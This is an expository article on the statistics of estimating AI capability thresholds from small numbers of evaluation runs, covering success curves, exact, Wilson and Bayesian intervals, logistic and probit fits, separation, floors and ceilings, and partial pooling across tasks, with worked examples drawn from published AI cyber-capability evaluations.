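# Estimating AI capability thresholds from few evaluation runs, and dividing an evaluation budget

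## What a capability threshold is, and how little a few runs say about it

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do. The evaluator gives the system a task, such as breaking into a practice computer network or repairing a faulty program, and checks the result. The system is the AI together with its scaffold, the tools and surrounding program through which it acts. A run is one independent attempt by a system at one task, and it usually ends in either success or failure. Developers and governments use these evaluations to judge whether a system can now do something dangerous and therefore needs stronger safeguards.

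Short tasks can be repeated thousands of times, but the tasks that bear on severe harm tend to be long and expensive. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most advanced AI systems, has built a simulated attack on a company network that it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Each attempt may use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that such systems read and write. The headline result in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) is based on ten attempts. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) used five per task in each test condition. An evaluator has to estimate from so few attempts how hard a task the system can manage, or how much effort it takes to get a success.

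### The success curve and its threshold

Both questions have the same mathematical form, and the vocabulary for it comes from drug testing. Some quantity x is called the dose. Let p(x) be the probability that a run at dose x succeeds. The graph of p(x) against x is the success curve, and the threshold is the dose at which the curve crosses a stated probability q, so that p(x) = q.

The dose can be task difficulty. A high jumper might clear 1.60 metres almost every time, 1.90 metres on half her attempts and 2.10 metres hardly ever, so her 50% threshold is 1.90 metres and her 80% threshold is lower. For AI systems, the usual proxy for difficulty is the time a skilled person needs for the task, and the threshold on that scale is called a time horizon.

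The dose can also be elicitation effort, which is whatever the evaluator does to draw the capability out, such as using more tokens per run, more attempts, better prompts, a better scaffold or extra training. Similarly, someone looking for lost keys might have a 20% chance of finding them within five minutes, 50% within half an hour and 80% within two hours, so the 50% threshold is half an hour. This curve rises with the dose, whereas the high jumper's falls.

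This definition has two problems. An effort curve can level off below q, and then there is no threshold to estimate, however many runs the evaluator does. On the difficulty axis, p(x) is an average over all tasks with the same difficulty rating, and those tasks can differ widely. Two tasks rated at four hours may have success probabilities of 95% and 5%. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) acknowledges that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly, and easily completes others that people find hard.

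### Thresholds and decision lines

A decision line is the capability level at which a developer or government has said it will act. People choose this line, whereas a threshold is a fact about a system that evaluators try to estimate. Confusingly, the policy documents call the line a "threshold".

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how the company tracks capabilities that could cause severe harm. OpenAI reduced the framework's levels to two and tied specific commitments to each. High covers capabilities that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical covers those that could open unprecedented new ones. Google DeepMind (2025) calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, and in April 2026 it added another type, Tracked Capability Levels.

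OpenAI's Astra shows that a capability threshold and the evidence about it can change independently. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, based on internal evaluations and expert assessment. In statistical terms, the upper end of the interval of plausible values was still above the threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported more evidence and placed the system at Critical. It describes a Critical system as one that, with the right tools and access, finds unknown security flaws and develops ways to exploit them across many well-protected targets, without a person guiding each step. That description includes no success rate or measured difficulty. Between the two announcements, OpenAI was also rewriting the framework itself, as Constantin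 (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, and such a rewrite can move a threshold without any new tests.

So someone has to translate the threshold's wording into a dose and a probability before evaluation runs can provide evidence about it. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025, set a longer-term goal of doing this by attaching a set of evaluations to each threshold and defining in advance which results would count as above it. The wording of the Critical level suggests that much of the translation still depends on expert judgement.

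### What to fix before the first run

An evaluator who chooses the axis, the level q, the set of tasks or the protocol after seeing the results can get almost any threshold from them. AISI gives a good example of a complete claim. It estimates that with 2.5 million tokens per task, in AISI's own setup, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in AISI's suite. If any of these details were missing, the 16-minute figure would have no definite meaning.

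The choice of axis depends on what the reader of the result wants to know. METR, a research non-profit that measures AI capabilities, set out the options in a July 2026 note. The note starts with the score an AI agent reaches as a function of expenditure, s_A(x), and the same curve for a human, s_H(x). Expenditure can be money, tokens or time. If the score is the probability of success on a single task, s_A is a success curve with effort as the dose.

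Most published evaluations report the score at a fixed budget. That is enough if the curve of score against budget flattens early, but if the curve is still climbing at the chosen budget, the score mostly reflects the choice of budget. An evaluation can instead fix a score and report the smallest budget that reaches it, which is the effort threshold defined above. Suppose a system solves some task in 20% of runs at 1 million tokens, 50% at 8 million and 65% at 50 million, the largest budget tested. An evaluation with a fixed budget of 1 million tokens would report a score of 20%, while one with a fixed score of 50% would report a threshold of 8 million tokens. The threshold for 80% is unknown and perhaps infinite. METR adds that new systems often reach scores that earlier ones could hardly have reached with any budget, so comparing the budgets needed for an old, easy score can miss most of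 the progress.

Human-equivalent measures also use the second curve. One fixes the agent's budget and measures how much a human would have to spend to match its score. Another, the expenditure horizon, is the largest budget at which the agent still matches or beats a human given the same budget. These measures are easier to interpret, and if the human equivalent were stable across tasks, it could be used to forecast performance on a task nobody has tried. However, the expenditure horizon has no finite value when an agent beats humans at every budget. METR declines to recommend one measure for all purposes. For a threshold used in decisions about misuse, effort seems the more natural axis, because the concern is what a determined person could achieve with a given amount of spending. For one about replacing skilled labour, difficulty in human hours fits better.

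The level q should depend on the harm. A 50% threshold is a reasonable summary of ability. If the concern is a system that people would trust to work unattended, 80% or more is more relevant, and METR observes that going from 95% to 100% reliability can be worth far more than going from 40% to 45%. If a single success would do the damage and the attacker can keep trying, q should be very low. A system that succeeds in 5% of independent attempts falls far short of a 50% threshold, but its probability of succeeding at least once in twenty attempts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

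A threshold claim is also about a particular set of tasks. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the test questions are only a sample of that population, and two systems can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy without differing clearly in generalized accuracy. Even generalized accuracy covers only questions similar to those in the test. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects time horizons to vary greatly across domains.

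The protocol is everything else that determines whether a run counts as a success, including the budget, tools, number of permitted answers, feedback, and scoring. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 submissions per run. In one condition, the system was told after each submission whether it was correct, and the run stopped at the first correct answer. In the other, it was told only that its answer had been saved. A success in the first condition therefore means a correct answer within 999 submissions, which is different from a correct answer on the first try, though both are recorded as 1.

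AISI deals with this by writing a plan for the evaluation before it gets access to the system. The plan covers methods, scoring, the elicitation procedure and the form of the headline claims. It leaves out the final prompts because AISI tunes those on the system itself. AISI uses different tasks for tuning and scoring, since using the same ones would inflate the estimate.

### What a handful of runs can establish

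Suppose a system fails all five of its runs on a task. If the runs are independent and its true success probability is p, this happens with probability (1 − p)⁵. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or about 45%, which is the one-sided 95% upper bound on p. A system that succeeds 45% of the time would still fail all five runs in about one evaluation out of twenty. After twenty failures in twenty runs, the bound is 14%. Getting it below 5% takes 59 straight failures, and getting it below 1% takes 299. For more than about 30 runs, 3/n is a good approximation of the bound. The evaluators who most need to rule out a 5% success rate rarely have the budget for 59 runs.

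The same reasoning gives an interval when some runs succeed. If three runs in ten succeed, we can rule out the values of p that would make that result too surprising. If p were below 6.7%, three or more successes would occur less than 2.5% of the time, and if p were above 65%, three or fewer would occur less than 2.5% of the time. The remaining values, from 6.7% to 65%, form the exact 95% interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval.

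Many evaluators use a quicker formula, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which relies on the central limit theorem and so needs a large sample. If every run fails, the standard error is zero, so even after five runs the interval contains only 0%, as if the true rate were certain. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tens of thousands of small evaluations with known true rates and found that these intervals missed the true rate much more often than they should. Even at 100 data points, nominal 95% intervals contained it 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed results, does no better. In the simulations of *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), bootstrap intervals for pass-or-fail data contained the true value only 69% of the time at 15 data points, compared with 96% for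 the Wilson interval, an approximate formula that works well in small samples. The gap was narrower on real evaluation data, at 86% compared with 96%.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, and regard the exact interval as too wide in practice. The difference is modest next to the width that all three share:

| Successes / runs | Exact 95% interval | Wilson | Bayesian, uniform prior |
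|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 5 | 0–52% | 0–43% | 0–46% |
| 0 / 20 | 0–17% | 0–16% | 0–16% |
| 3 / 10 | 7–65% | 11–60% | 11–61% |
| 6 / 10 | 26–88% | 31–83% | 31–83% |
| 30 / 100 | 21–40% | 22–40% | 22–40% |

(In the exact column, the upper ends for zero successes, 52% and 17%, exceed the 45% and 14% above because a two-sided interval allows only 2.5% of surprise at each end.)

The rows for ten runs are real results. AISI's simulated network attack, The Last Ones, has 32 steps. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first system to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI reported 6 of 10 for a newer checkpoint, a later saved version of the same AI. These results don't establish that the success rate doubled, because the exact intervals, 7% to 65% and 26% to 88%, overlap from 26% to 65%.

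What the ten runs establish depends heavily on q. At q = 50%, neither result shows whether this attack lies within the system's threshold, since both intervals contain 50%. At q = 80%, the April result shows that the checkpoint fell short, but the May result leaves the matter open. A cautious defender would ask about a low q, such as 5%, and ten runs were plenty to show that both checkpoints had already passed it. They were far too few for a question about reliability.

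Besides whether each of the ten runs succeeded, AISI recorded how many steps the system completed. The April checkpoint averaged 22 of the 32 steps, and the next best system, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Partial credit gives some information about systems that never finish. But ten runs of 32 steps don't provide 320 independent observations, because a system that gets stuck early can't show whether it could complete the later steps. McFadyen and colleagues list The Last Ones as one task.

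### Prior, posterior and interval

The last column of the table uses Bayesian statistics, as do later sections. The analyst starts with a prior, which states how plausible each value of p is before any runs. The analyst then reweights each value by how probable it makes the observed results, and the reweighted distribution is called the posterior. A uniform prior treats every p between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. After s successes in n runs, it gives a standard distribution, Beta(1 + s, 1 + n − s), as the posterior. For 3 successes in 10 runs, that is Beta(4, 8), which has a mean of 33% and 95% of its weight between 11% and 61%.

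That range is a credible interval. Given the prior, p lies inside it with 95% probability, which is what people usually take an interval to mean. A confidence interval, such as the exact one, instead comes from a method that, over many repetitions, produces intervals containing the true value at least 95% of the time.

With few runs, the prior matters a lot. After five failures, a uniform prior gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of 39% on the success rate. A sceptical Beta(1, 9) prior, with a mean of 10%, gives 19% from the same results. Compared with the uniform prior, it is equivalent to adding eight failures that never happened. Bowyer and colleagues use uniform priors so that the error bars depend only on the results, and they warn that an informative prior introduces bias if it can't be justified. Uniform priors seem the right default for a safety claim, since a sceptical prior lowers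 the bound without any additional runs.

A posterior also helps with the comparison that the overlapping intervals left unresolved. With uniform priors for both checkpoints, the probability that the newer one has the higher success rate on The Last Ones is about 90%. A conventional significance test gives weaker evidence. Under Fisher's exact test, a split at least this lopsided would occur 37% of the time if the two were equally good, though Bowyer and colleagues consider that test overly conservative in small samples. The newer checkpoint also finished AISI's second simulated attack, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, and the earlier one had not finished it. The newer checkpoint is probably better, but ten runs of each are too few to show by how much.

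### Variation that the interval leaves out

Every interval so far accounts only for random variation between repeated runs of one system on one task under one protocol, but claims about capability are nearly always broader than that.

Tasks differ in difficulty, so repeated runs on one task can misrepresent a whole suite. If a system succeeds 90% of the time on half the tasks and 10% on the other half, its average is 50%, but twenty runs on one task will give an estimate near 90% or near 10%, with a reasonable-looking interval around it. Using real data, NIST separates variation between questions from variation between repeats of the same question. A group of systems averaged roughly 83% on each of two sets of questions from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard, one about reading simple tables and one about logical fallacies. The systems were fairly consistent when they repeated a table question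 and varied more from one question to the next, while on the fallacy questions they varied more between repeats. Extra runs would therefore be more useful on new questions in the first set and on repeats in the second.

Tasks also come in families that share a template or theme, and results within a family tend to be correlated. Ten tasks from one family therefore provide less information than ten unrelated ones. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated data grouped in this way, the exact and Wilson intervals missed their stated coverage, as the other intervals did, because both assume independent results. Only a Bayesian model that accounted for the grouping kept its stated coverage at every sample size.

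Systems also vary, as the two checkpoints suggest, and a new scaffold around the same AI counts as a new system here. Effort shifts the whole curve. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still making progress on The Last Ones at the 100-million-token limit, so its success rate of 3 in 10 applies to that budget. All ten attempts were also made at one dose, so they estimate the height of the success curve only at that point. A threshold is a position along the dose axis, and finding it requires runs at several doses and an assumption about the shape of the curve between them.

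## Fitting a success curve to one system's runs

Most analysts start from the logistic curve, an S shape with two adjustable numbers, a and b:

logit p(x) = a + b log₂ x

The logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). It equals 0 at 50%, 1.39 at 80% and 2.94 at 95%. It has no upper or lower limit, so a straight line on the logit scale always gives a probability between 0 and 1. If the logarithm of the dose is taken to base 2, the slope b is the change in the logit each time the dose doubles, and a slope of 0.69 means that each doubling of the dose doubles the odds of success. The slope is positive if the dose is effort and negative if it is difficulty.

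Setting p = q and solving for the dose gives the threshold:

log₂ x_q = (logit q − a) / b

At q = 50%, the threshold is −a/b, a ratio of two estimates. When there are few runs, problems usually come from the estimate of b, the denominator.

The same curve can be written with its threshold as a parameter. Holmes and Schmitt (2026) used this form in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* for 3,840 attempts by AI systems at 50 problems from a website of computational mathematics puzzles. Their curve is logit p = β(log h − log t), where t is the time fast human solvers needed and h is the 50% threshold. This form is useful for putting a prior on the threshold itself.

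The probit curve replaces the logit with the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve. You can picture each run as having a hidden tolerance, normally distributed in log dose, and succeeding when the dose exceeds it. The biologist Chester Bliss coined the word "probit" in 1934, and toxicologists used the method to relate pesticide dose to the share of pests killed. R. A. Fisher added a fast fitting method in 1935, in an appendix on doses that left no survivors, and the statistician David Finney later wrote the field's standard book, *Probit Analysis*. Logit and probit curves nearly coincide for success rates between about 10% and 90% but differ in the tails.

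### Four token caps, ten runs each

Suppose an evaluator gives a system one task under four token caps, with ten separate runs at each cap. Here, a run that reaches its cap without succeeding counts as a failure, although treating it as censored can provide more information.

| Token cap | Successes in 10 runs | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2 | 20.4% |
| 2 million | 4 | 38.8% |
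| 4 million | 6 | 61.2% |
| 8 million | 8 | 79.6% |

The arithmetic is easier if we measure the dose as u, the number of doublings above 2.83 million tokens, which is the middle of the range. The caps are then at u = −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and the model is logit p = a + bu. The maximum likelihood estimates are the a and b that make the observed counts most probable. For a logistic curve, these are the values for which the expected total of successes equals the observed total, both unweighted and with each success weighted by its u. The results are symmetric, so a = 0, and solving for the slope gives b = 0.908. The fitted 50% threshold is u = 0, or about 2.8 million tokens.

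The standard errors depend on how sharply the likelihood falls away from its peak. Each run contributes p(1 − p) to the information about a, and p(1 − p)u² to the information about b. Over the 40 runs these add up to 8.00 and 8.49. Centring the dose has made the covariance zero, so the variances are 1/8.00 = 0.125 and 1/8.49 = 0.118, and the standard errors are 0.354 and 0.343.

The delta method treats the threshold as if it were a straight-line function of a and b near their estimates. Writing t for the threshold in doublings, its variance is approximately

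(V_a + 2tV_ab + t²V_b) / b²

where V_a and V_b are the variances and V_ab is the covariance. At t = 0 the standard error is 0.354 / 0.908 = 0.389 doublings. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.76 doublings either way, a factor of 1.70, so the 95% interval runs from 1.7 to 4.8 million tokens.

Fieller's method avoids the straight-line approximation, and *Methods for confidence interval estimation of a ratio parameter* sets out the trick behind it. If t is the true threshold, then a + bt is zero. That is a sum of estimates and much easier to handle than a ratio. The interval keeps every t for which the estimated sum lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors from zero:

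(a + bt)² ≤ 3.84 (V_a + 2tV_ab + t²V_b)

With a = 0 and V_ab = 0, this rearranges to t² ≤ 3.84V_a / (b² − 3.84V_b) = 0.480 / (0.825 − 0.452) = 1.29. The threshold then lies within 1.14 doublings of the centre, so the interval runs from 1.3 to 6.2 million tokens. This interval is wider because the slope is uncertain, and a shallower line would reach 50% success further from the centre.

The extra width depends on g = 3.84V_b / b², which is 0.55 here. When g is close to zero, the two intervals are nearly the same. When g exceeds 1, the slope's 95% interval includes zero and Fieller's interval has no outer limits.

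That happens if the evaluator has only three runs at each cap. If the estimated curve stayed the same (a thought experiment, since three runs can't produce a 20% success rate), both variances would grow by a factor of 10/3, the slope's standard error would rise to 0.63, and the slope would be only 1.45 standard errors from zero. The denominator in Fieller's formula would become 0.825 − 1.508, which is negative, and every value of t would satisfy the inequality. Twelve runs are compatible with an almost flat line, which can cross 50% at a thousand tokens or at a trillion. The delta method would still give a finite interval of 1.1 to 7.4 million tokens.

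Clinicians have met the same problem. *Effective doses of propofol and oliceridine fumarate for painless hysteroscopy* estimated the anaesthetic dose that works for 95% of patients, with g = 0.884. The delta interval was 1.84 to 2.61 mg/kg, and Fieller's was 2.02 to 8.31 mg/kg. The study reported the delta interval, partly because 8.31 mg/kg is far above any dose a clinician would give. That seems the wrong fix, because the knowledge that high doses are implausible came from outside the trial and should be stated in a prior.

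Fieller intervals mostly do better than delta intervals in simulations. In *A statistical measure for the skewness of X chromosome inactivation based on case-control design*, a genetics paper that also estimates a ratio, delta intervals generally had the worst coverage, and likelihood-ratio intervals had coverage closest to the stated 95%. A likelihood-ratio interval includes a threshold if some curve with that threshold fits the data nearly as well as the best curve overall. For the 40 runs above, the interval is 1.4 to 5.6 million tokens.

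The likelihood-ratio interval also helps when Fieller's method gives too wide an interval. Suppose the three-run evaluation yields 0, 1, 2 and 3 successes at the four caps. The fitted slope is steep, at 2.3, but its standard error is 1.2, so Fieller's interval is again unbounded. The likelihood-ratio interval is 1.5 to 5.4 million. When the curve is steep and there are few runs, the slope's standard error is a poor measure of how strong the evidence for a slope is. The likelihood-ratio interval is also approximate with twelve runs, but it is the better of the two here.

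A precise estimate of the 50% threshold doesn't guarantee precise estimates at other success levels. In the ten-run example, the fitted 80% threshold is 8.1 million tokens, just above the largest cap. The delta-method interval is 3.2 to 21 million tokens, and the Fieller interval is 4.4 to about 200 million. An evaluator who needs the 80% threshold has to place runs at higher doses.

### When all the failures lie below all the successes

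Now suppose the three-run evaluation gives 0, 0, 3 and 3 successes. The threshold appears to lie between 2 and 4 million tokens, but maximum likelihood gives no finite estimate of the slope. Any line that crosses 50% in that range fits better if it is steeper, so the likelihood keeps rising as the slope goes to infinity. Fitting software either gives a warning or stops at a huge slope with an even bigger standard error.

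Statisticians call this complete separation. Ghosh, Li and Mitra (2015), in *On the Use of Cauchy Prior Distributions for Bayesian Logistic Regression*, also describe quasi-complete separation, in which successes and failures mix only at the boundary. With counts of 0, 1, 3 and 3, for example, the slope still goes to infinity, and the fitted threshold is exactly the 2-million cap, whatever the true threshold is.

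Small evaluations often produce such data. If the true success probabilities are 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, the results of three runs at each cap will separate in about 11% of evaluations. If the true curve is steeper, with a slope of 2 per doubling, the figure is about 47%. So the fit is most likely to fail for systems with the sharpest thresholds. The problem can also occur during resampling. Holmes and Schmitt computed their intervals by refitting the curve to resampled sets of problems, and they discarded resamples where the fit did not converge, which can happen when a system has attempted few problems. Discarded resamples are unlikely to be typical, so analysts should report how many they discard.

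A weakly informative prior makes the estimate finite again. It rules out absurd curves while barely changing ordinary ones. In *A weakly informative default prior distribution for logistic and other regression models*, Gelman, Jakulin and colleagues (2008) based their default prior on the observation that a change in one input rarely moves the logit by more than 5, which is enough to take a probability from 1% to 50%. The prior is a Cauchy distribution, which is bell-shaped with very heavy tails. They rescale each input to a standard deviation of 0.5 and give its slope a prior scale of 2.5, which works out to 1.1 per doubling for the four caps. They give the intercept a looser scale of 10.

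Ghosh and colleagues found the Cauchy prior's tails too heavy for separated data and preferred normal priors there. With separated data, the likelihood doesn't rule out enormous slopes, so only the prior can limit them, and a Cauchy prior still gives them considerable probability. Gelman and colleagues had chosen the Cauchy because it predicted better on average across many datasets, most of them presumably not separated. For success curves fitted to a dozen runs, lighter tails look safer.

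The separated counts 0, 0, 3 and 3 show how much the prior can affect the result. Suppose the slope per doubling has a half-normal prior (a bell curve restricted to positive values) with scale 2, and the log threshold has a normal prior centred on 2.8 million tokens with a standard deviation of two doublings. The 95% credible interval for the threshold is then roughly 1.6 to 4.9 million tokens. Reducing the slope prior's scale to 1 widens the interval to roughly 1.2 to 6.5 million. The runs determine the interval's centre, but much of its width comes from the analyst's view of how steep such curves tend to be. Reporting the interval under two or three slope priors shows readers this dependence. The threshold prior matters little here, but it would matter a lot if every run had failed, because then only the prior would limit how high the threshold could be.

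### Floors and ceilings

A logistic curve runs from 0% to 100%, and real success rates often don't. Guessing sets a floor: on a question with four options, a system that knows nothing scores 25%. Broken tasks and careless failures set a ceiling. If a tenth of the tasks have a faulty checker that rejects correct answers, no amount of effort takes the average above 90%. A single task has a ceiling too if the system sometimes submits an answer in the wrong format. A curve with floor c and ceiling d is

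p(x) = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−(a + b log₂ x)))

*Unraveling the genetics of arsenic toxicity with cellular morphology QTL* fitted this kind of four-parameter curve to cells' responses at different concentrations.

When a curve has a floor above 0% or a ceiling below 100%, a "50% threshold" can mean two things. *Dose-Response Analysis Using R*, a guide to fitting such curves, distinguishes the relative effective dose, where the response is halfway between the floor and ceiling, from the absolute effective dose, where the response is 50%. The guide describes the absolute dose as usually more relevant for pass-or-fail data. With a floor of 25% and a ceiling of 90%, the relative dose is where the success rate is 57.5%. A report that uses relative doses for one system and absolute doses for another is comparing different quantities.

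With a slope of 0.908 per doubling of tokens, a guessing floor of 25% lowers the observed 50% point by 0.76 doublings, so the system appears to need 1.7 times fewer tokens to solve half the questions than it would without guessing. A ceiling of 90% raises the observed 80% point by the same factor, and the observed success rate never reaches 95%.

Fitting a plain logistic curve to such data causes a further error. Suppose a system has a ceiling of 90% and a steep rise around 4 million tokens (a slope of 2 per doubling), and is tested equally often at six caps from 1 to 32 million. Its true success rate crosses 50% at 4.3 million tokens and 80% at 8.2 million. A plain logistic curve fitted to the exact success rates, with no sampling noise, puts these thresholds at 5.1 and 10.9 million. The few failures at high caps would be nearly impossible under a steep curve that climbs to 100%, so the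 fitted curve is flatter. It also gives a 95% threshold of about 26 million tokens, although the system never exceeds 90%. On a difficulty axis, careless failures on easy tasks flatten the fit in the same way, and the 50% threshold comes out too low, which again understates the system's capability.

Four difficulty levels are too few to fit a curve with four free parameters, because the curve can pass through every point and leave no data to check the fit. It is better to fix the floor from the task's design (25% for four-option multiple choice, zero for a secret string nobody could guess) and to estimate the ceiling from an audit of the tasks or from runs on very easy ones.

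### Assuming less about the shape

Isotonic regression assumes only that the success rate never falls as effort rises. It pools neighbouring results that are out of order and leaves the others unchanged, so 2, 5, 4 and 8 successes out of ten become rates of 20%, 45%, 45% and 80%. The rates in the original example are already in order, and interpolating on the log scale between 40% at 2 million tokens and 60% at 4 million again gives a threshold of 2.8 million. The anaesthetic study also used isotonic regression as a check, and the resulting estimate of the 50% dose was within 3% of the probit estimate.

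The estimates agree, but their certainty differs greatly. Taken alone, the 2 successes in 10 at one end of the tested range have an exact 95% interval of 2.5% to 56%, and the 8 in 10 at the other end have one of 44% to 97%. Both intervals include 50%, so an analyst who judged each cap separately could not confine the threshold to the range from 1 to 8 million tokens. The logistic fit gave 1.3 to 6.2 million even by Fieller's method. It is more precise because it assumes a shape for the curve, which lets all 40 runs inform the estimate of where the curve crosses 50%. Splines, which are flexible smooth curves such as those fitted to METR's data, assume less about the shape than a logistic fit but more than separate estimates for each cap.

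Outside the tested doses, isotonic regression gives no estimate, only the bound that success at higher doses is at least as high. A parametric curve gives a number, and the number depends on which curve the analyst picked. Four curves fitted to the same 40 runs give these thresholds, in millions of tokens:

| Assumed curve | 50% | 80% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic in log tokens | 2.8 | 8.1 | 27 | 94 |
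| Probit in log tokens | 2.8 | 8.1 | 22 | 52 |
| Same chance of success with every token | 3.1 | 7.2 | 13 | 21 |
| Logistic with a 90% ceiling | 2.7 | 9.2 | none | none |

The third row assumes that each additional token brings success with the same small probability, so p = 1 − exp(−0.223x), with x in millions. The maximised log-likelihoods of all four curves lie within 0.1 of each other, so we can't choose between them from these runs. The choice hardly matters inside the tested range, but three of the curves give 99% thresholds that differ by a factor of more than four, and the fourth never reaches 99%. An interval computed from a single curve doesn't include this uncertainty about which curve is right.

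Holmes and Schmitt faced the same choice on the difficulty axis and tried both the logistic curve and an exponential one, in which each extra unit of task length carries the same chance of a fatal mistake. After they grouped the problems into bins, the exponential form had a median R² of 0.92 across the 22 best-covered systems, which they call moderate support. But the exponential has only one parameter, so its 80% threshold is 32% of its 50% threshold for every system, while the logistic curve lets that ratio vary. *Development of a dose-response model for porcine cysticercosis*, a study of parasite infection in pigs, evaluated five forms on its data. Trying several forms is good practice when the threshold is near the edge of the tested range.

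### Instruction capacity as an effective dose

In *Instruction Capacity*, Kutomanov (2026) applied effective doses to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI language system from 2024. The dose is the number of instructions it must follow at once. Each instruction is a rule for replacing one word with another, such as "lake" with "stone", in a meaningless stream of words, and a program checks every replacement. The system answered 2,958 requests of 1 to 256 rules each, which yielded 642,430 scored replacements.

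Kutomanov's final analysis divides each kind of load (text length and position, share of words to replace, number of rules, place of the rule in the list) into bins, estimates each bin's effect on the logit, and then draws smooth curves through the estimates. An earlier version assumed a curve from the start, but Kutomanov could not reliably tell from the data whether text length had a linear or a logarithmic effect. Kutomanov dropped bins in which every replacement was right, or every one wrong, because separation again left them with no finite estimate.

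Requests also varied in difficulty, so the analysis gives each one a random shift on the logit scale, with a variance of 5.9. To get 95% of replacements right across all requests, the logit for a request of median difficulty must be 4.97, compared with 2.94 if all requests were equally difficult. At 50% the shifts cancel by symmetry, so variation in difficulty affects the threshold for high reliability but not the 50% threshold.

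Under the lightest load, the reported capacity at the 95% level is 36.6 ± 5.4 rules from the bins and 38.1 ± 6.1 from the smooth curves, with delta-method intervals. At the 50% level, the corresponding estimates are 43.9 ± 6.6 and 46.1 ± 6.6. When every word in the text needs replacing, the 95% figure falls to about 18 or 19 rules. A similar calculation for answer length gives a 50% point of 11,890 words. The longest text had 10,240 words, and Kutomanov labels the 11,890 estimate an extrapolation.

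However, these capacities are not thresholds in the ordinary sense. Kutomanov assigns each rule a penalty in logits, adds up the penalties for the whole list, and finds where the total equals the margin above the required level. But only one rule governs each replacement, so its own success probability doesn't fall by the summed penalty. The capacity is therefore not the point at which an individual replacement's success probability falls to q, as the paper acknowledges. With the published coefficients, a replacement governed by the last of 37 rules under the lightest load still has a logit of about 16 for a request of median difficulty, which means a failure rate well below one in a million. Even at 128 rules, the most the fit covers, the logit is about 14. The ordinary 95% threshold under those conditions would lie far outside the tested range, where its value would depend almost entirely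 on the assumed curve.

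## Sharing information across tasks and systems with partial pooling

Forty runs on one task were enough for a usable success curve. If an evaluator instead spreads forty runs evenly over ten tasks and estimates each task only from its own four runs, all ten intervals will be too wide to be useful. But if the tasks resemble one another, the other 36 runs also provide some information about each task. Partial pooling uses that information without assuming that the tasks are identical.

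### The shrinkage weight

Suppose a system solves one task in 8 of 10 runs, and the average success rate across the group of tasks is 50%. With no pooling, the estimate for this task is 80%. Complete pooling merges all the runs and gives every task the same estimate, 50%. The best estimate usually lies between the two, and it is closer to 80% the more the tasks' true success rates differ.

Let y be the task's observed logit, se its standard error and θ its true logit. Suppose the true logits in the group follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ, so that τ² is the between-task variance. Treating all the tasks as draws from one distribution assumes exchangeability: before seeing the results, the analyst has no reason to expect more of one task than of another. The log of the posterior density of θ is then, up to a constant,

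−(y − θ)² / (2se²) − (θ − μ)² / (2τ²)

Setting its derivative to zero gives the estimate:

θ̂ = w·y + (1 − w)·μ, where w = τ² / (τ² + se²)

Statisticians call the move towards μ "shrinkage". The weight w on the task's own data is close to 1 if the tasks differ a lot or the task has many runs, and close to 0 if the tasks are nearly alike or the task has few runs. The posterior standard deviation is √w · se, so pooling also narrows the interval.

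For 8 successes in 10 runs, y is 1.39 and se² is 1 / (10 × 0.8 × 0.2), or 0.625. With μ = 0, the estimate depends on τ as follows:

| τ, in logits | Weight on the task's own runs | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (complete pooling) | 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 60% |
| 1 | 0.62 | 70% |
| 2 | 0.86 | 77% |
| Infinite (no pooling) | 1 | 80% |

If μ and τ are right, pooling reduces the squared error, averaged over tasks, from se² to w·se², a cut of 38% at τ = 1. But a task that really is much easier than the rest gets a worse estimate, because pooling pulls its estimate towards the others.

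### Working with counts

The normal formula breaks down when a system succeeds in all three of its runs, because the observed logit is infinite. The beta-binomial model avoids this by working with the counts. It assumes that the tasks' true success probabilities follow a Beta(α, β) distribution, and that each task's successes are binomial given its probability. After s successes in n runs, the posterior mean is

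(α + s) / (α + β + n)

The population therefore has the same effect as α extra successes and β extra failures. With a Beta(1, 2) population, which has a mean of 0.33, results of 0/3, 1/3 and 3/3 give estimates of 0.17, 0.33 and 0.67. Each estimate is halfway between the observed rate and the population mean, because the three extra runs count as much as the three real ones. The intervals stay wide, from 0.5% to 52% after 0/3 and from 28% to 95% after 3/3.

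To estimate α and β, the analyst looks at how much the tasks' observed rates vary. If every task has n runs and the population mean is m, the variance of those rates is

[m(1 − m) / n] × [1 + (n − 1)ρ], where ρ = 1 / (α + β + 1)

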